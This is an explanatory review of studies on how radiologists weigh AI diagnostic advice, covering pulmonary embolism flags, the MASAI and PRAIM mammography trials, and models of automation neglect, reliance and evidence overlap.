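The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. Only the AI flagged a clot in about 940 scans, and only the radiologist diagnosed one in about 850. Because the AI flagged few scans, the 940 are a large share of its flags, while the 850 are a tiny share of its negative results. The same gap appears in the other direction, since the AI had flagged 85% of the scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot and had flagged nothing on 98% of the rest (both percentages are calculated from the table). The AI had no access to the radiologists' diagnoses, so its 13-point gap has nothing to do with trust, and the radiologists' gap may have nothing to do with trust either.

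A study of Aidoc's pulmonary embolism program at Northwell Health found a smaller gap in the same direction. Among 32,501 scans, radiologists and the program agreed on 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*).

How often radiologists agree with the program doesn't measure accuracy, because both can be wrong. It doesn't measure reliance either, since a good radiologist who ignored a good program would still agree with it most of the time. A radiologist who is always right can even appear to distrust the program, because they reject all its false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such programs averaged 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If 10% of patients have a clot, only about 41% of the average program's flags would be right, and a flawless radiologist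 would reject the other 59%. The program in this health system must have raised fewer false alarms, because it flagged only 10.7% of scans and the average program would have flagged about 21%. But nobody knows how many of its flags were wrong.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

In the first year, radiologists rejected almost 30% of the program's flags. By the second year the rate had fallen to about 12%, and it then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2% to 3% of the scans the program had not flagged.

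Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its flags carefully. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags are right. Radiologists who reject 30 dismiss at least 18 real clots, and if they later reject only the 12 false flags, they have learned to judge every flag correctly. But if only 70 are right, the radiologists who rejected 30 may have made no mistakes. When they later reject only 12, they accept at least 18 false alarms, and those patients may take blood thinners for clots they don't have. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open and add a third, that hospitals that fear liability may encourage radiologists to go along with the AI.

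The flags or the patients may also have changed. Three sites supplied nearly all the first year's scans, and others joined later. If the only change had been that radiologists accepted flags they would once have rejected, the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot should have risen by almost two percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no change in that share. However, it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of that size.

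They also report that radiologists differed widely even after five years, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none. Chance probably explains part of this. The less active half of the 169 radiologists read only 1,920 scans in total, an average of two or three flags each, and a radiologist who sees two flags can only reject none, half or all of them. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% (p = 0.037), while experience made no clear difference.

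Radiologists could move the cursor over an alert's preview image for a closer look. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of flags. Agreement was 81% both among radiologists who looked at 8% of previews and among those who looked at 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked least bypassed the program, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. That is plausible, but agreement rates don't show which group was more accurate.

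### Using a second scan to judge the first

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' nearest substitute for a diagnostic standard is a second scan. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that this group included only about 48 patients in whom the radiologist alone had seen a clot and 26 in whom the AI alone had.

| Second scan | Radiologist alone saw a clot the first time (about 48) | AI alone saw a clot the first time (about 26) |
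|---|---|---|
| Neither saw a clot | 26 | 17 |
| Both saw a clot | 7 | 8 |
| Radiologist alone saw a clot | 15 | 1 |
| AI alone saw a clot | 0 | 0 |

A clot's absence from the second scan is weak evidence that it was never there, because clots can dissolve with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot the first time, they both saw one again in only 36% of the repeat scans. The 26 cases where the clot was gone therefore don't establish that the radiologist was wrong. The nine cases where the radiologist diagnosed a clot the second time don't establish that the AI was right either, because a new clot could have formed.

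The patients who had a second scan were also unusual. They made up only about 7% of those with an initial disagreement, and they presumably had the scan because they were still ill or their doctors were unsure.

The mortality data are also inconclusive. The paper's table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% of patients before the program to 5.13% afterwards, a difference of about five standard errors, although its abstract reports no change in mortality. One-year mortality barely changed. The program may not have caused the rise, since the later period included the pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%.

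Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan a causal analysis that could separate the program's effect from such changes. For some years, only some sites had the program. If all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, any extra change at the sites with the program can be attributed to it. The researchers also plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists. If chance decides who reads a scan, radiologists who diagnose more clots differ from their colleagues in skill or caution rather than in the patients they see. The researchers could then estimate how the program affected radiologists' skill, their balance between false alarms and missed clots, and patients' deaths and complications.

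No such analysis seems to have appeared by early October 2026. If one does appear and shows that patients benefited, it still may not show how often radiologists followed wrong flags. To work that out, the researchers would want to know how radiologists without the program read scans that it would have got wrong, but the vendor supplied the program's output only for scans made after the rollout.

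### When radiologists questioned the AI

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched what radiologists did when an AI disagreed with them. They spent more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, with 40 radiologists at a US teaching hospital. They recorded over 1,000 cases in three departments, where radiologists used AI to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer or estimate children's bone age. Radiologists formed their own judgement first and then clicked to see the AI's result. The result often differed from the radiologist's judgement, and none of the programs explained their results.

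Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgement. The program missed some of the nodules (small, possibly cancerous spots) they had found, and even more often it marked places where they had found nothing. The radiologists zoomed in on each mark, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist who was puzzled by three marks rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly recognised two marks as protruding bone.

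Radiologists in the other two departments mostly ignored the AI, or accepted its results without much reflection. Seniority doesn't explain the difference, because senior and junior radiologists used the programs in similar ways. Attitudes to AI were also similar. The images may be part of the reason, because a CT scan gives radiologists many more slices and settings for investigating a mark than a mammogram or an X-ray does. The lung radiologists were also willing to spend extra time on the AI's results because they valued them. With only three departments, it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

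Lebovitz and colleagues did not compare the readings with a diagnostic standard, so it is unclear whether the lung radiologists' careful checking made them more accurate. The radiologists investigated disagreements with the program. When neither they nor the program found a nodule, they felt reassured and moved on, so they did not look again for nodules that both had missed.

### Fewer missed cancers in the Swedish trial

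Screening trials can show whether AI helps overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

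| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

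The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20% but did not prove a reduction.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). It came mainly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so roughly 1.2 per 1,000 women in the comparison group probably still had an undetected cancer when the count ended. Finding these cancers earlier could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The position paper is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to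 the lymph nodes.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI can have a net benefit, whereas AI had no average effect in the chest X-ray experiment. But MASAI changed both the number of radiologists who read each mammogram and the information they saw, so the benefit may not come entirely from better use of advice.

It also doesn't show what happened when the AI was wrong. In MASAI, a cancer that the AI scored below 10 got one reader instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in its cohort, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If low scores or missing marks caused radiologists to overlook cancers they would otherwise have found, as the Nottingham experiment suggests they might, those cancers would probably appear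 later as interval cancers. The number of interval cancers did not clearly rise, so either any such harm was small or the cancers the AI helped to find made up for it.

### Alerts after a normal reading in Germany

The German PRAIM study recorded how radiologists responded when an AI contradicted them in daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed it at a conference with a head radiologist.

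The program, made by the company Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had an alert called the safety net, which appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
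| Radiologist saw the alert after a normal reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

In real practice, radiologists who had first recorded an unaided reading changed it in response to 48% of the alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts. That is probably true of many of them, but the other radiologist might have flagged some.

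At least 9% of the women whose alerts radiologists saw had cancer, far above the BI-RADS biopsy threshold of 2%. Radiologists who couldn't tell good alerts from bad ones should have accepted them all. But the radiologists could examine the region each alert pointed to, and perhaps they rejected only the false alarms. The 1,156 rejected alerts might include many cancers or none, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate them after two to three years of follow-up. Without those results, we can't say whether the 48% acceptance rate was too low, too high or about right.

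In the main analysis, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled women at about the same rate, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive.

These results are less certain than MASAI's because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for these choices. Before the adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in cancers detected and reversed the difference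 in recalls. The adjusted analysis passed several checks, including one with a placebo intervention that showed almost no effect, as it should. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

PRAIM also provides rare evidence on wrong reassurance in practice, because the AI program assessed the mammograms in the comparison group too. The table compares the examinations it tagged as normal in the two groups. The rates are calculated from the published counts, without adjustment.

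| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Among women whose mammograms the AI tagged "normal", radiologists in the AI group found cancer only about half as often as those in the comparison group. The tag may have led them to overlook some cancers, and they read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. But they recalled slightly more of these women, which you would not expect if the tag had made them complacent. The difference in detection rests on 45 cancers and could be due to chance (a rough test gives p = 0.06). Radiologists' choice of software could also explain it. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a tagged mammogram could switch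 to the other software, which had better zoom, and submit the report there. If neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the final report, the cancer would count towards the comparison group.

Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if no radiologist had read the tagged mammograms in the AI group, the gain in cancers found would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. This small difference may understate the value of human checking, because it includes only the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. If the tag made them less careful, an unaided reader would have found more.

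## One failure of calibration or two

Radiologists reject a good deal of correct AI advice and also follow wrong advice. In a 2025 RSNA press release, Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". The two findings come from studies that differ in almost every respect.

| Study | AI output | How often the AI was wrong | Unaided reads | Comparison | Result |
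|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS category | 30% of test cases | No | Right against wrong suggestions | 80–82% correct with right suggestions, 20–46% with wrong ones |
| Kim and colleagues | Marks on arteries | False marks on half the examinations | Same readers | Own unaided reads | False marks significantly changed only inexperienced readers' ratings |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Marks on mammograms | 20 of 30 cancers not marked correctly | Other readers | Reads without the program | Found 21% of unmarked cancers, against 46% |
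| Taib and colleagues | Marks with scores | Missed 14 of 40 cancers, marked 14 of 20 healthy cases | Same readers | Own unaided reads | Sensitivity on missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Positive or negative, with marks | 31% of cancers, 4% of healthy cases | Same readers | Own unaided reads | Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, specificity rose from 67% to 86% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Written findings and diagnosis | 25% of cases | No | Right against wrong advice | Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses |
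| Bernstein and colleagues | "Normal" or "abnormal" | 13% of cases | Same readers | Own unaided reads | Missed 21–33% of cancers called normal, against 3% |
| Prinster and colleagues | Diagnosis with explanation | 25% of cases | No | Right against wrong advice | 85–93% correct with right advice, 24–26% with wrong advice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Probability of each finding | Natural errors (AUC 0.85) | Same readers, in two of three designs | Bayesian benchmark | No average gain, too little weight on the AI |
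| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Flag or no flag | Unknown | No | Agreement with the AI | Rejected almost 30% of flags in the first year, about 12% in the second |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Alert after a normal reading | Unknown | Yes, before each alert | Later diagnosis, for women recalled | Accepted 48% of alerts |

Only Agarwal and colleagues compared stated probabilities with a Bayesian benchmark, so the evidence of underweighting in these studies comes from one experiment. Most of the others recorded decisions, and most of the experimenters chose how often the AI would be wrong. A difference between two rows could therefore come from the format of the advice, the error rate, the readers or the scoring.

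Three main explanations could reconcile the findings. Radiologists may give the AI partial weight, which would lead them both to follow wrong readings and to underweight correct ones. They may be unable to tell right advice from wrong. Or they may be making several separate mistakes.

### Partial weight can produce both results

Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the AI is right for 90% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it. If its evidence is independent of the radiologist's, a positive result should multiply the odds of disease by nine and a negative result should divide them by nine. In the model that best fits Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26. A radiologist who underweights the AI to that degree, with b = 0.26 and d = 1, multiplies or divides the odds by only about 1.8 (nine to the power 0.26).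 She diagnoses the disease when its probability exceeds 50%.

The table follows two patients who both have the disease.

| Unaided read | AI result | After underweighting the AI | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Positive (right) | 54% | 86% |
| 60% | Negative (wrong) | 46% | 14% |

The AI's result changes her decision both times, improving it for the first patient and worsening it for the second. Following a wrong suggestion doesn't prove that she overweighted the AI's result, because a perfect Bayesian would have made the same mistake with much more confidence. An experimenter who saw only the second patient would wrongly conclude that she had relied too much on the AI.

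This radiologist follows the AI across the 50% line only when her own estimate is between 36% and 64%. A Bayesian reader would do so anywhere between 10% and 90%. The next table extends the example to many patients. It assumes that a radiologist working alone is right 75% of the time, that her unaided probabilities are calibrated, and that their log-odds follow a bell curve among patients with the disease and among those without it. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Agarwal and colleagues.)

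| Reader | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Underweights the AI (b = 0.26) | 86% | 60% | 84% |
| Bayesian | 99% | 17% | 91% |
| Copies the AI | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The Bayesian reader does very poorly when the AI is wrong but still makes the fewest mistakes overall. She scores 82 points lower when the AI is wrong than when it is right, compared with a gap of 26 points for the radiologist who underweights the AI. So a large gap, which several experimenters have taken as a sign of excessive reliance, can also come from using a good program well.

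The example depends on the AI's reliability. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, as in the Cologne test cases, the Bayesian reader would read 90% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 52% when it was wrong. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Cologne results, because the Cologne readers had reason to expect a better program than the one they got, and their task had more than two possible answers.

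Giving AI advice partial weight can also explain why beginners follow more wrong suggestions. A beginner gets less evidence from the image, so more of her estimates are close to the threshold between two decisions, where a small change in her estimate is enough to change her decision. An expert who starts with an estimate of 80% and gives a wrong negative result from the AI the same low weight ends at 69% and keeps her diagnosis.

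The explanation fits the Rhode Island chest X-rays less well. The simulated AI's "normal" label should have divided the odds of cancer by about nine, but with b = 0.26, a radiologist would divide them by only 1.8. If she orders a CT scan at any probability above 10%, the label would make her drop the scan only if her own estimate was between 10% and about 17%. Low weight could explain the rise in missed cancers, from 3% to as much as 33%, only if about 30% of the radiologists' estimates fell within that narrow band and almost none fell below it. If they gave the label full weight, the band would extend to about 51%, and it is much easier to believe that 30% of the estimates fell within that range.

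That calculation rests on five readers, four X-rays and an assumed threshold. It suggests that those radiologists gave a plain "normal" label more weight than Agarwal and colleagues' participants gave a list of probabilities. Radiologists may weight different kinds of AI output differently.

A more serious problem comes from the chest X-ray experiment itself. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if automation neglect is the only error, AI assistance always improves diagnostic quality. The reason is easiest to see when d = 1, where a reader who gives the AI too little weight ends up between her unaided estimate and the Bayesian benchmark. If this partial adjustment changes her decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too. She therefore makes only changes that a Bayesian reader would also make, though she misses some of them. Her decisions must improve on average, but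 by less than they could have.

Their participants did not always benefit from the AI's advice, and when the AI was uncertain, they revised their assessments on average in the opposite direction from the Bayesian reader. Giving the advice too little weight would make those revisions too small but would not reverse them, so something else must also have gone wrong.

### Following the AI on the wrong cases

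The main problem may be when radiologists rely on AI rather than how much. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The table compares five ways of handling the disagreements.

| Reader | Correct suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions resisted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Switches on 40%, at random | 40% | 60% | 54 |
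| Switches on 80%, at random | 80% | 20% | 38 |
| Switches on 60% when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong | 60% | 80% | 34 |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 30 |

The reader who switches to the AI's suggestion in a random 40% of cases makes 42 errors by rejecting correct suggestions and 12 by accepting wrong ones. She therefore relies on the AI both too little and too much, although she follows a single rule. She makes both kinds of error because she cannot tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

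Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate how often people follow advice from whether they follow it in the right cases. They give a formula for people who cannot tell good advice from bad:

accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share overridden × (1 − AI accuracy))

Schoeffer and colleagues apply their analysis to all of an AI's recommendations, but it also works for disagreements alone. If the AI is right on 70% of disagreements, every ten additional switches prevent four errors on average. A reader who learned to trust this AI more would therefore improve without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Another of their results implies that a reader who switches on fewer than 40% of these disagreements cannot be more accurate than one who always switches, however well she chooses the cases.

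The selective reader in the table has some ability to spot mistakes but still does worse than someone who always switches. She keeps her own answer 52 times and is right in only 24 of those cases. To beat always switching, she must be right in more than half of them. Similarly, the less experienced readers in the Cologne study would have scored higher by copying the AI.

The two middle columns are the measures that the review by Raees and Papangelis calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues proposed them, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). In their framework, reliance is appropriate only if the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. By this standard, none of the five readers relies appropriately. Terms vary widely between frameworks. Schemmer and colleagues use "correct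 AI reliance" for cases where someone starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, while a rival framework calls this "beneficial over-reliance".

For a reader who switches at random, the two percentages always add up to 100. A total above 100 shows some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the selective reader's total is 140. Schoeffer and colleagues use a single score from 0 to 1 for the quality of reliance, but it is only comparable between people who follow advice equally often. A reader who switches at random 40% of the time scores 0.6 and one who does so 80% of the time scores 0.3, although neither can tell good advice from bad.

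Guo and colleagues identified the same puzzle outside radiology. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers conclude that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when the same researchers examine individual decisions, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which means relying on the AI too much.

Their division of errors into reliance loss and discrimination loss resolves the puzzle. Suppose the images contain enough information to identify all 30 wrong suggestions. The random 80% switcher makes 38 errors. Switching in the best 80 cases would mean adopting all 70 correct suggestions and only ten wrong ones, so ten of the 38 errors are reliance loss and the other 28 are discrimination loss. The selective reader switches 48 times and makes 34 errors. Switching in the best 48 cases would still leave 22 correct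 suggestions unused, so 22 of her errors are reliance loss and the other 12 are discrimination loss. She should rely on the AI more, whereas the 80% switcher mainly needs to choose better when to switch.

Guo and colleagues applied this division to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but correcting the overall rate would have helped very little. The participants were recruited online and weren't experts, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

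Some evidence suggests that changing how much people follow advice is easier than improving their choices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But with one format, participants overrode 37.7% of wrong suggestions when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they did not, and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some methods that reduce over-reliance increase under-reliance.

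The inexperienced Cologne readers may have agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often, which fits poor discrimination well. In the Munich aneurysm study, the very experienced readers kept finding aneurysms, and false marks did not change their ratings as a group. This would be expected if expertise helps people identify bad advice.

But discrimination loss describes a pattern of errors without identifying its cause. Even the radiologist with b = 0.26 in the earlier example discriminates to some extent. She adopts 46% of the correct suggestions that contradict her and resists 80% of the wrong ones, only because she is less sure of her answer when she is wrong. The Bayesian reader adopts 96% of the correct ones and resists only 23% of the wrong ones, so she would look over-reliant if judged by the second figure. Both rates can therefore result from how a reader weights the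 evidence, without any separate skill at judging the AI.

Counting switches also leaves out most of what Agarwal and colleagues measured. Their radiologists usually moved their estimates a few points towards the AI's instead of adopting or rejecting its answer. A theory about choosing between two answers does not predict the size of these moves or explain why they went in the wrong direction when the AI was uncertain.

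### When the AI repeats what the radiologist already knows

Radiologists may instead make several mistakes at once. Agarwal and colleagues find that a model with both automation neglect and signal-dependence neglect describes their data best. A radiologist may give the AI too little weight because she doubts its accuracy, and also fail to notice that its evidence repeats her own.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how neglected overlap can turn a useful AI into a harmful one. They divide the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

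benefit of AI = value of its new information − loss from using it badly

The first part depends on what the AI adds to the reader's knowledge, not on how accurate it is on its own. An AI that repeats what an expert has already seen in the same X-ray may be very accurate and still add almost nothing. If the second part is larger than the first, the reader does worse with the AI than without it.

One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If the two flags are independent, both together raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI always flags the same people as the doctor, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who wrongly treated those flags as independent would put it at 83.1%. This mistake is most dangerous for rare conditions,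 where a confident diagnosis requires several pieces of evidence.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap by imagining that the reader and the AI each draw on a common pool of small clues. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's clues that the reader already has. If the AI uses eight clues and the reader knows six of them, λ is 0.75. A Bayesian reader would count only the two new clues, but a reader who neglects the overlap counts all eight, so she counts six of them twice.

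In their model, the effect of AI assistance on such a reader depends on λ and on the AI's precision, which grows with the number of clues it uses:

- If λ is below one half, any AI improves on the reader working alone.
- If λ is above one half, a weak AI makes her worse, and a stronger one helps once its precision passes a threshold. The threshold is (2λ − 1) times the combined precision of her own evidence and her prior knowledge.
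- If λ is higher still, the reader with AI is never better than both the reader alone and the AI alone.

For example, suppose the reader's evidence from the case is as precise as her prior knowledge, and λ is two-thirds. An AI then helps her only if it is at least two-thirds as precise as her evidence. Once it is about 1.1 times as precise as her evidence, the AI alone does better than the two together. Assistance is the best choice only in the narrow range between these values, and that range disappears when λ reaches 0.75.

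Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, if each new program draws additional clues at random from the same pool. A better image-reading program would still repeat much of what radiologists see. Random sampling is a strong assumption, because developers could train a program specifically to find what radiologists miss, which would reduce the overlap.

### Why the two errors can cancel

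In Amin and colleagues' model, the reader gives the AI full weight, so the model covers neglected overlap but not automation neglect. If she instead multiplies the AI's precision by b and otherwise reasons as before, a weak AI harms her only if λ is above 1 − b/2. This cut-off is 0.5 at full weight (b = 1), as in Amin and colleagues' model, and 0.87 at b = 0.26. Giving the AI too little weight therefore protects a reader from most of the harm of counting evidence twice.

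The next table shows one case. The overlap is 0.7, the AI is half as precise as the reader's own evidence, and her prior knowledge is as precise as that evidence. (The extension and these numbers are not from Amin and colleagues.)

| How the reader uses the AI | Expected squared error, compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Neglects the overlap and gives the AI a weight of 0.26 | 2.3% lower |
| Neglects the overlap and gives the AI full weight | 2.4% higher |
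| Bayesian | 2.9% lower |

The reader who makes both mistakes gets most of the possible benefit from the AI. If a hospital persuaded her to give the AI full weight, she would do worse than with no AI at all. The same persuasion would help a reader whose only mistake was underweighting. The best reason to treat the two errors as separate is that a remedy for one can do harm if the other remains.

The combination also fits the main results of the 227-radiologist experiment. The average benefit in this example is too small for most experiments to distinguish from zero. Agarwal and colleagues show that neglecting the overlap between the AI's evidence and the reader's own can do harm for particular pairings of the two, even if the average effect is not harmful; underweighting alone cannot cause such harm.

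Neither paper proves that overlap caused the harm. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ to future work, and their model covers estimates of a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, scored by squared error. A radiologist's yes-or-no decision could behave differently. Part of the harm may also have a simpler explanation: radiologists took the AI's inflated probabilities at face value. They could make that mistake even if the AI's evidence were completely independent of their own.

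### When the AI changes what the radiologist sees

Any explanation based on weights assumes that the radiologist gets the same evidence from the image with and without AI. But if she searches less carefully when the AI marks nothing, she loses some of that evidence. A cancer she never looks at cannot raise her own estimate of the chance of cancer, and weighting the AI's advice correctly will not recover the lost evidence.

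Searching less thoroughly could explain why very experienced radiologists in Munich handled false marks well while those in Nottingham missed many unmarked cancers, since expertise helps little with a spot the reader did not examine. But the direct evidence is weak, because the Nottingham readers' eye movements changed only slightly. Radiologists in the German screening study read mammograms faster when they were tagged as normal, but many of those images were probably easier to read.

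Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* distinguishes automation bias, broadly meaning believing the machine too much, from "automation complacency", which means trusting it when it overlooks something. Kottler, quoted in the article, thinks that in both cases the AI changes how suspicious radiologists are without their realising it. If she is right, one mechanism could cause both false alarms and missed cancers, and the separate names would not be evidence against that.

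The explanation by separate failures also has a weakness. It can fit almost any result after the fact, because the weight is adjustable, the overlap is unknown and the change in search is unmeasured. It needs support from experiments in which the different causes would produce different outcomes.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Change to the experiment | Too little weight | Poor discrimination | Neglected overlap | Reduced search |
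|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers record an unaided read before seeing the AI's output | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement | Fewer missed cancers when marks are missing |
| Readers give the AI more weight | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises if the AI is right in most disagreements | Accuracy falls where the AI adds little | Search could become even less careful |
| The AI uses evidence that the reader doesn't have | Readers still gain too little | Readers still follow the wrong cases | The harm disappears | No clear change |

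The first and simplest change is to show the AI's marks only after an unaided read. The radiologist has then already searched the whole image, so the marks cannot make that search less careful. If the AI's failure to mark an abnormality still did just as much harm, reduced search could not be the main cause. If it did less harm, reduced search would not be the only possible explanation, because people also tend to stick to an answer they have recorded.

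None of the studies in the first table made this comparison with the same missed cancers. Guo and colleagues discuss an experiment outside medicine in which participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again, and either saw the AI's recommendation from the start or made their own prediction first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. But a defendant's profile is a short list of facts, so participants had little to search.

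In the same experiment, participants gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and no single probability threshold separated the yes predictions from the no predictions. When Guo and colleagues compared both kinds of answer on a common scale, people with AI did better than people alone when they gave probabilities, but only about as well when they gave yes-or-no predictions. If radiologists behave similarly, a study that records only decisions and one that records only probabilities could reach different conclusions about the same readers.

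A decisive experiment would therefore ask radiologists for both. It would randomly assign right or wrong AI output to the same images, and show it to some readers immediately and to others only after they had read the image unaided. The probabilities would show how much the AI changed readers' estimates, and random assignment would ensure that images with wrong output were no harder on average than those with right output. Comparing the two groups of readers would show how much of the harm came from readers searching the images less.

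## Changes to AI assistance that have been tested or proposed

Researchers have tried to improve how radiologists use AI by explaining its advice, delaying it, hiding part of it, or having the AI read some cases alone. Each change needs to be tested for its effect on both following wrong advice and underweighting correct advice, because reducing one error can increase the other.

### Explanations and warnings

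An explanation of an AI's advice should help a radiologist tell good advice from bad. On chest X-rays, a box around the relevant region helped doctors more than a typical image of the disease did, but only when the advice was right. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations on mammograms, and in a second study they tested whether a video about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI changes how radiologists use its suggestions.

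The two studies had 92 radiologists in total, but the article does not report how many took part in each. Each radiologist made 30 decisions, assigning a BI-RADS category to each breast on the same 15 mammograms. The simulated AI's suggestion was wrong for eight of the 30.

In the first study, one group saw only the AI's suggestions. A second group could also open a heat map of the suspicious area, and a third could open the heat map and a chart of attributes such as the lesion's shape and the patient's age. In the second study, everyone had both the heat map and the chart. One group watched no video, and the others watched a video about the benefits of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both.

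Across both studies, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors.

The studies could have missed a moderate effect, since the seven groups averaged only 13 radiologists each. Radiologists who had the chart looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it was barely tested. Radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of cases. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so heat maps from a real program might work differently.

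A warning that made these radiologists more sceptical in general would probably have made them less accurate. On average, they got about 4.8 of the 22 breasts wrong when the AI's suggestion was correct, and corrected only about 2.2 of its eight wrong suggestions. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Overall, 64% of their decisions were right, compared with the 73% they would have got right by copying every suggestion.

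Attitudes may affect how often radiologists reject good advice, but the evidence is weak. When radiologists looked at a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category, 96% of those decisions came from people who had not watched the purely positive video. But six of the seven groups had not watched it, so the figure would be about 86% if the groups were equal in size and the video had no effect.

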